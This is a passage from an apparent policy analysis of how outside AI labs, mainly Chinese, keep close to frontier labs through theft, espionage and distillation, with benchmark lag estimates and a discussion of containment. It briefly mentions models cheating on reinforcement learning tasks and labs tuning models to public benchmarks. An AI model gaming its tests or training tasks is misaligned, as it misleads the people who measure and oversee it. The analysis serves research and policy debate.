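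The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that the most advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A lab could also use stolen weights privately to train its own models, and outsiders would see only that its models had improved.

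### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved computing systems. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors first put the total at more than 500 files and later at more than 1,000.

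While still at Google, Ding dealt with one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding also applied to a programme backed by the Chinese government to attract technical talent.

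The January 2026 verdict covered seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence of that and threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports, but he let the theft convictions stand.

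On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but the sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months. The government is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

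The defence argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this as a defence to theft. But if so many people could open the files, they were hard for Google to secure. The case also contains no good evidence of how much the files were worth to a lab trying to catch up.

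In August, Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted Chhabria's ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing, he later described it as a "systematic, brazen effort". If the August description is fair, one poorly organised employee managed to copy secrets for a year at a company with long experience of computer security.

### Other cases, and sanctions on the companies that benefit

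Recent US prosecutions have also dealt with military technology. According to California Insider, Gong Chenguang was sentenced in November 2025 to 46 months for stealing secrets about detecting missiles, almost four times Ding's sentence. Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing hacking tools that he had sold to a Russian broker. Suspected theft can also involve two American AI labs. In August 2025, xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI, though the lawsuit alone doesn't prove the claim.

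The Williams case led the US government to sanction the Russian broker in February 2026. This was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which lets the government punish foreign companies without a trial. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that the Act requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly carry out or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy.

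On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan under the law, along with the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing and is trying to get the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

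Sanctions can reach a company that benefits from a theft even if the thief never appears in court. They may freeze the company's assets in the United States and restrict its access to banks. As with the Entity List, the threat is weaker for a lab with little American business to lose. The law also works slowly. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and the companies faced no sanctions until more than four years later.

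### East Germany's industrial spies

Court cases show what people took but seldom how much it helped. East Germany offers better evidence of the benefit, because its foreign intelligence service recorded incoming information in a database that survived the state's collapse. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched these records from 1970–1989 to branches of industry. They compared each branch's total factor productivity (its output from a given amount of labour and capital) with that of its West German counterpart.

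The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more in branches of industry that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. Even so, East German industry remained far less productive than West Germany's.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, and it was greatest in industries that were already close to the West German level. Both results probably apply to AI, since a lab with capable researchers can recognise the one document that matters and act on it. East Germany also faced Western export controls on advanced equipment, much as Chinese labs do on chips, and stolen documents could not replace machines the country was unable to buy. Glitz and Meyersson also found signs that spying displaced East Germany's own research.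 Zhu Wenjia has a similar worry about distillation, that a lab relying on it learns less about its own methods.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI labs. A planned economy may have wasted knowledge that a competitive company would use well. A factory also needs years to turn drawings into products, while stolen weights can be used without that step. The East German figure is therefore a better guide to stolen methods than to stolen models, and even for methods it is an average over whole industries and two decades.

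### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Several spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had provided detailed information, and the Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spying saved at least eighteen months. A saving of one to two years would have cut the Soviet lag by roughly a fifth to a third.

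The stolen information confirmed which approaches worked, so Soviet scientists could avoid some dead ends. But they still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Holloway records that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, said that about 100 tonnes of uranium captured in Germany saved the project about a year. The captured uranium saved roughly as much time as all the spying, or somewhat less.

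Computing power has a similar role in AI. A state without chips would gain little from a stolen training method, just as the Soviet Union would have gained little from Fuchs's drawings without uranium. Stealing a method would also save less if part of it was already public. The US government published a long official account of its bomb project in August 1945, so not everything Soviet scientists learned about the project came from spies.

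The Soviet case is a poor guide to stolen weights for two reasons. Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model and can copy it at no cost, while no spy could have brought home a working bomb and had it copied that way. Soviet scientists also repeated many of the experiments, partly because their leaders feared that the Americans had planted false information. A lab can check a stolen model much faster by running a few tests on it.

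### Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Khan had access to secret designs, partly because his employer asked him to translate technical documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of two types of centrifuge and the companies that supplied their parts.

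Pakistan began building an enrichment plant the following year, enriched a little uranium in 1978 and could make enough for weapons by the mid-1980s. Its engineers knew from the designs what to make, but they still had to buy special steel and precise components abroad and learn to keep thousands of fragile machines running. In 1983, when Pakistan already had the technology, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

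Nobody knows how much time the theft saved. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that many countries could develop simple centrifuges without foreign help, and that several small teams had done so within a few years. If he is right, the stolen designs mattered less than people usually assume, and Pakistan might eventually have succeeded without them.

The AI equivalent of Khan's list of suppliers would be a document that reveals which companies provide a leading lab's equipment, data or practice tasks. It could be more useful to a follower than another description of the model. Khan's career also shows that having the designs guarantees little. His network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran from 1987, but Iran did not announce its first enriched uranium from a centrifuge cascade until 2006. Libya bought thousands of parts and gave up in 2003 without a working plant.

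A buyer of stolen chip designs would probably still need a factory and people who could run it. A copy of a model's weights, by contrast, would work as well as the original for any buyer with a few dozen suitable chips, and a thief could sell copies to several outside labs and still keep one.

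## How closely outside labs follow, and which channel explains it

On most broad tests, the best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimate depends heavily on the test. For example, one analyst put Kimi K3 about six weeks behind on one index and about five months behind on another. It is less clear why the lag is so short. US agencies attribute this mostly to distillation, while several people who follow Chinese labs closely think distillation helps but matters less than the labs' own training. The defences that American companies introduced in autumn 2026 may eventually provide better evidence.

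### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI's published figure for the lag of open-weight models is an average of daily lags over a period. For each day, Epoch finds the open-weight model with the highest score so far, then the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one. The day's lag is the time since that date.

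Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The best score in the world was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore level with the frontier just before Gemini 3 Pro's release, a lag of five months. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If none had appeared by 28 May, it would have reached 6.3 months.

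Scores are uncertain, with a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI therefore draws many random samples of the benchmark results and recalculates every model's score for each sample. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the model beats that leader in at least 5% of the samples. The table shows how much Kimi K2.6's lag depends on this 5% threshold.

| First leading model that Kimi K2.6 has not caught up with | Released | ECI | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
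|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 5.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 2.4 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 2.0 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 1.5 months |

Suppose Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.2 Pro in 12% of the samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 3%. The rule is generous, since a model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as level, so Kimi K2.6 counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro but not with GPT-5.3 Codex. Its lag is then 2.4 months, about half the lag found by comparing scores directly.

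### The latest figures

From January to May 2026, open-weight models were four months behind on average by this rule, or six months if catching up required a strictly higher score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. This does not mean that Chinese labs follow less closely than open-weight developers in general, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the two comparisons cover different periods and use different rules. The Chinese comparison treats two models as equal only if they score within one point of each other.

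The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag, about eight months, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions the labs could not have seen. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found the model closer to GPT-5, although it nearly matched the leaders in mathematics.

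For cyberattacks, the most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It warns against using this result to predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it has seen.

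The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give the lag in months, but the gap to the frontier is large.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (best two models) |
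| Score on ExploitBench (41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine) | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Ordinary customers, who use those models with safeguards on, would get less from them, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

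As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on a separate cyber index for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. CAISI rates GLM-5.3 highest among open-weight models for cyberattacks. This lag is slightly longer than the British figure for GLM-5.2, but the tests differ, so the two results do not show that the lag grew.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Kimi K3 convinced some observers that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular test of web design. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

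scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the lag of Kimi K3 in two ways. On the index published by the research firm Artificial Analysis, it was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit Kimi K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

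SCSP later gave Kimi K3 an ECI of 158 and Fable 5 an ECI of 163. Fable 5 had stood at 160 in July, but the gap between the two models was about five points both times. Scores shift whenever Epoch AI adds results, so the later scores can't be reliably compared with its table from May. Looking up 158 in that table would make Kimi K3 appear to be less than three months behind.

Evaluators also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and Kimi K2.6 needed 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of AI agents. Measured from GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time was six months, well short of a halving. The British cyber tests also suggest that the lag is shrinking, while Epoch AI's average for open-weight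 models rose from three months to four. CAISI finds the gap is widening, and The Decoder notes that it has stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index.

It is therefore uncertain whether the lag has shrunk much since early 2025, though the gap was certainly much wider before then. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to 9 by November 2025.

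### What distorts the estimates

A lab can raise its benchmark scores without making its model much better at anything else. Cloutier and colleagues explain that developers can write reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the researchers' collection of tests, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. Labs also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, but scaling01 points out that none covered cyberattacks, biology or long documents.

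Private tests make this kind of tuning harder. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks the Chinese labs may be teaching to the test without meaning to. Epoch AI accepts that its figure for open-weight models may be too low for this reason. The difference between public and private results probably explains part of the disagreement between CAISI, which uses some private tests, and the indexes based on public ones.

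The second distortion comes from models that the leading labs have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected customers got it on 7 April, and the general public got Fable 5, which scores about the same, on 9 June. The central forecast by scaling01 is that Moonshot will reach that level on 23 December. If so, its lag will be 9.9 months counted from Anthropic's internal use, 8.5 from the limited release and 6.5 from the public one. The longest figure is the relevant one for an agreement that regulates what labs build, and the shortest is relevant to someone worried about what criminals can buy.

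Leading labs have long held models back before release, so the practice affects the length of the lag more than its trend. OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a shorter delay, about 114 days, between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. By scaling01's estimate, OpenAI's models gain 14 ECI points a year, and Anthropic's gain 25 if Mythos Preview is included. A model four months behind is therefore about 5 points below OpenAI's trend and 8 below Anthropic's. Similarly, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but Fable 5 had already reached 60.

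All these lags are backward-looking. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes them from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. Governments usually care more about the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it until the follower reaches that level. scaling01 forecasts a forward-looking lag of 6.6 to 12.5 months between Chinese models and Mythos Preview, about twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag.

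### How much computing power the followers lack

Chinese labs have a large shortage of chips, and whatever lets them follow so closely has to make up for it. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI had spent even more. The shortage is probably smaller at larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

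Epoch AI thinks the overall shortage has stayed about the same, but it could soon grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese companies back. Leading labs can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said early in 2026 that the gap in AI might be widening. He was more confident in June, after the release of GLM-5.2. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Tang replied that it would happen sooner.

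Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough estimate of how much computation the labs have to make up for through efficiency. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5, which OpenAI released 173 days earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that it took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but labels that figure speculative. On these figures, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation.

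Better algorithms explain part of this. If they cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, the central estimate for pre-training, then 173 days of progress would cut it by a factor of 1.6. At the faster but less reliable estimate of tenfold a year, they would cut it by a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of between four and seven unexplained. Distillation may account for it, but so may Moonshot's own inventions, tuning to the benchmarks, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

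### How much computing distillation saves

Epoch AI has tried to estimate directly how much computation distillation saves. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's solutions, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, these models matched others that had used several times as much pre-training computation. On the competition problems in MATH, they matched models that had used more than a hundred times as much. Such a large difference between the two benchmarks suggests that neither figure measures the saving across all of a model's abilities.

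Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the American Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so distillation can account for at most a sixfold saving in training text. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its large ones, are probably several times smaller, but people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

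Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the computation needed several-fold, but doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. The evidence is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the examples are hard to compare. One reduced the training text needed, another made the model smaller, and nobody knows exactly how either translates into computation.

The formula behind the earlier table of catch-up times also turns a saving into months. If a follower has a fraction 1/*s* of the leader's computing power, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of *g* each year, its lag in months is

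12 × ln(*s*) / ln(*g*)

| Yearly reduction in computation (*g*) | Tenfold shortage | Tenfold shortage, with a threefold saving from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 27 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 6 months |

Only the last figure is close to the measured lag. If progress is that fast, distillation could halve the lag of a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. But the tenfold rate comes from benchmark scores that already include the benefits of distillation, so this estimate partly counts them twice. If progress is slower, the predicted lag is about twice the measured one even with a threefold saving, and the labs must have other advantages or a smaller shortage of computing power than the one used in the formula.

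### The dispute over the main cause

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' development. The US official who spoke to Reuters called it the main reason the gap had narrowed. The dates make the official's claim hard to accept in full. Most of the narrowing that SCSP found came before February 2025, but the agencies trace the extraction back to late 2024 at the earliest, and Anthropic's largest counts are from the summer of 2026. The known campaigns cannot explain progress that came before them, though Chinese labs may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing.

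Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks people overstate the effect of distillation. Like Lambert, he sees distilled data as a good starting point and credits reinforcement learning with the big gains that follow. He says adding another model's attempts during reinforcement learning would do harm. The hard parts are writing varied practice tasks and stopping the model from cheating on them, and a lab has to do both itself.

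Millidge says a lab with no distilled data to start from could let its model try each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts. This works but takes more computing. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 without any starting examples, and the model learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd habits.

Millidge also compares distillation with how American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to hire experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs could hire their own experts, but they copy from models because it is much cheaper. He has some interest in defending distillation, since Zyphra also trains on other models' output.

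Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, reached a similar view after visiting most of the leading Chinese labs. He found that China has no mature industry selling training data to AI companies, and one team told him the vendors it had tried delivered poor work. Independent labs such as Moonshot and MiniMax therefore distil to get data quickly, while companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi can use data from their other businesses. Xu expects that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chip-making machines.

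Anthropic's later accusations do not fit this account well. In the September report, published after Xu wrote, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, far more than to any independent lab, and also accused Xiaomi. A large company may distil heavily because distillation is cheap, even if it could manage without it. But if the allegations are true, these companies distilled despite having other sources of data.

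Nathan Lambert gives distillation somewhat more credit. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he describes it as a way to get more computing power. A Chinese lab may have money that it cannot spend on chips, and paying for an American model's answers lets it use American chips indirectly. That is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. He still doubts that distillation is crucial to what these labs achieve after pre-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. In his later essay, he adds that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3.

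Lambert, Millidge and Xu explain in more detail than the agencies how distilled data enters a model. Their account agrees with the laboratory evidence that reinforcement learning can make up for much of the data a student model was never trained on. However, none of them has seen the labs' training records. Even if labs could replace distilled data, as the three claim, the data may still have made a significant difference. For example, distilling could save a lab six months over reaching the same result another way.

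### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic's counts look like a measure of how much the labs gained, so Lambert converted its February figure into tokens. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens:

16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

16 million × 25,000 = 400 billion tokens

The supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens. The three labs that Anthropic accused in February would therefore have collected 8 to 20 times as much. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model, and that a fine-tuning set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be quite reasonable.

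The same assumption gives very different totals for other campaigns.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Compared with Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | About a tenth to a fifth |
| Three labs together, February report | 16 million | 160 to 400 billion | 8 to 20 times |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 75 to 190 times |

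The number of tokens per exchange is a guess. Epoch AI estimates MiniMax's share of the February total at about 100 billion tokens, or 7,700 per exchange. Lambert's assumption about exchange length would put MiniMax's share between 130 and 325 billion. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing token counts.

Even an exact count of the exchanges would be a poor measure of their effect. Many of them probably never became new training examples, and a model usually learns less from the hundredth example of a skill than from the first.

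Distillation can also work with a small number of tokens. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, close to the upper figure for DeepSeek's campaign in the table. Lambert nevertheless expects that campaign to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He may be right, because many of the requests asked Claude only to grade answers, which the total number of tokens doesn't show.

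The effect also depends on what the lab would have done otherwise. Suppose a lab teaches its model a skill by training it on 10 billion tokens of Claude's answers, and the model scores 70. If the model would have scored 68 with answers from an open-weight model, using Claude added two points, even if every example in the training set came from Claude.

### Why benchmark curves cannot separate the causes

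Sorrel's scores did not show how many of its sixteen points came from copying, and neither does a real lab's benchmark curve. A researcher could try to estimate how much each possible cause contributed by comparing many labs, but the causes have all grown together. Since 2024, Chinese labs have expanded their reinforcement learning, hired more people, found more chips and allegedly extracted more answers, and outsiders don't know how much of each any lab did. SCSP, which wants the United States to act against distillation, accepts that benchmark data alone cannot separate China's own progress from the gains from distillation.

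To look for a sudden change in the pace of progress, scaling01 used the Artificial Analysis index and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Large-scale distillation is one possible explanation. Another is that following is generally easier than leading, since the leaders have already shown which direction works. The index also covers skills that labs can easily train for. Luck may explain part of the result too, because scaling01 chose the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

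The pattern of a model's strengths may be more informative than its overall score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is close to the frontier in web design and programming but far behind in developing cyberattacks. The Decoder suggested in July that distillation might explain the gap. The public versions of American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so a distiller can collect plenty of their ordinary code but few working exploits. This explanation also fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot asked Claude mostly for programming, data analysis and tool use.

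However, a lab that never distilled anything might have the same strengths. Every lab works on programming because it is the most profitable use of AI, while exploit development needs specialised practice tasks that Moonshot may not have built. GLM-5.3 makes the evidence harder to interpret, because Anthropic alleges that its developer, Zhipu, did extract cyber capabilities from American models.

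The best evidence would come from inside a lab. Moonshot could train the same model twice, once with American models' answers and once without, and compare the results. Labs routinely run smaller experiments of this kind to decide which data to use, so some of their researchers probably know roughly how much those answers help. They have little reason to publish this while the US government is threatening sanctions.

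### The test that the new defences offer

Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October and November 2026 that distillers were getting far less of the hidden reasoning from the two labs' models. If that is right, Chinese models trained after the change should fall further behind if distillation was decisive, and lag by about the same amount as before if it was only a convenience.

The formula for the lag implies that a lab losing a threefold saving in computation would fall behind by roughly 6 more months if algorithmic progress is fast, or 13 if it is slow. If distillation was saving the lab only a fifth of its computation, losing it would add two or three months at most. A change that small would be hard to notice, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and the lag moves by several months anyway.

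The published measurements stop too early to show any effect from the new defences. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had released by August, before the defences were introduced. Labs can also keep using answers they have already saved. A new training run takes about three months in Epoch AI's example, and the lab then has to test and release the model. The first models that depend mainly on data collected after the defences were introduced will probably appear in the spring or summer of 2027.

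Even then the result may be ambiguous. Distillers can still use final answers, summaries and open-weight models, and Kimi K3 is a better open-weight teacher than any available a year earlier. If the lag stays constant, it might only be because the outside labs found substitutes. If it grows, the defences might not be the only cause, since the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in November, just as the defences took effect, and the American labs may be speeding up.

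Comparing the labs accused of covert distillation with other Chinese labs would help isolate its effect. ByteDance and Tencent face the same chip controls and American competition as the accused labs, but nobody has publicly accused them of covert distillation. Suppose that by the end of 2027 the accused labs' lag has grown from five months to nine, and ByteDance and Tencent's lag from six to eight. Two of the accused labs' four extra months would then reflect conditions that all Chinese labs share, and the other two could reflect the loss of distillation. The comparison would be imperfect, because ByteDance and Tencent have more computing power than most of the accused labs and the chip controls may affect them differently.

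If Xu is right that independent labs depend most on distillation, losing it should set Moonshot and MiniMax back more than Alibaba and Xiaomi. Evaluators would need private tests to check this, because a lab that loses a source of good data has more reason to train its models for public tests.

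## Whether outsiders can be contained while the channels stay open

The first evidence of how the new defences affect outside labs will arrive in 2027. A government that negotiates an agreement before then will have to judge without it whether members can contain those labs. Containing a lab means keeping it well behind the members, or at least putting off the day it passes them. The case that this can be done has five premises:

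1. Outside labs depend heavily on what leaks from the leaders.
2. Members can narrow the channels a great deal.
3. Outside labs cannot make up the loss through their own work.
4. The delay is long enough to be useful.
5. Members can bear the cost.

All five are matters of degree. How much the members need from each depends on whether they keep improving their own models or stop.

### How much outside labs depend on leaks

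Chinese labs do better than their chips alone would suggest. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's. It cites an estimate that this should leave China about 13 months behind, which is twice the lag that 80,000 Hours reports. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, the same effect as quadrupling China's chips.

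These numbers fit together suspiciously well. The formula that converts a chip shortage into a lag gives 13 months for a 16-fold shortage if the computation needed for a given result falls about thirteenfold a year. At the same rate, a fourfold shortage gives six and a half months, the lag 80,000 Hours reports. Someone may therefore have reached the estimate by subtraction, attributing to distillation everything the shortage doesn't explain, including the labs' own inventions and any tuning to benchmarks. The thirteenfold rate is also high. At the central estimate for pre-training, 2.8-fold a year, a 16-fold shortage would imply a lag of 32 months.

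Beren Millidge's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) rejects the view that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. He may be right that it would not stop, but containment requires only that leaks supply a large share of the outsiders' progress, perhaps half. The evidence is too weak to establish or rule out a share that large.

Cloutier and colleagues think that rivals eventually work out every advance. That is probably true, but members of the agreement could still gain by reducing leaks to delay them.

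Members face a bigger difficulty in having to narrow several channels at once. If distillation supplies half of what leaks, and papers, hiring and theft supply the rest, a 90% cut in distillation reduces the total by only 45%. The cuts of 90% or more that Anthropic reports apply to hidden reasoning, not to final answers. Epoch AI points out that leading labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, which would stop nearly all distillation of those models. But the labs would lose sales, and ideas would still get out through papers and departing staff.

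### Whether they could do the work themselves

Kevin Xu of Interconnected expects Chinese labs to replace distilled data soon, because companies will start selling them training data once there is enough demand. Similarly, Soviet scientists would probably have built an atomic bomb without their spies, but a year or two later.

The best argument that outsiders can be contained is that members have some control over the outsiders' own work, which runs largely on members' chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and the biggest source is rented data centres abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data, to use about 300 servers they had rented there. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian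 government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

This control will probably weaken with time, so the third premise is plausible for a few years but doubtful over a few decades. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, but finds the longer run much harder to predict because China may learn to make enough good chips of its own.

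### What the delay is for, and what it costs

A delay of a few months would give the leading labs time to help repair important software, but it would do little for Scher and colleagues' goal. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) until researchers know how to make such systems safe. They think that even five years might be too short for this, and that the halt could last for decades. An outside lab would spoil the plan whether it was five months late or ten.

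The drawbacks of containment also depend on its aim. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider it implausible that AI companies could protect their secrets from the most capable states, and say that trying could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these people would send much of the talent abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move to an isolated site.

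Cheaper security measures, such as limiting how many people know the whole training recipe, also slow research. But slower research hurts a lab less if it has agreed to stop building larger models than if it is racing to build them. Labs can therefore adopt strict security most easily during a halt, although most of their secrets may already have leaked by then.

### A simple model of leading and following

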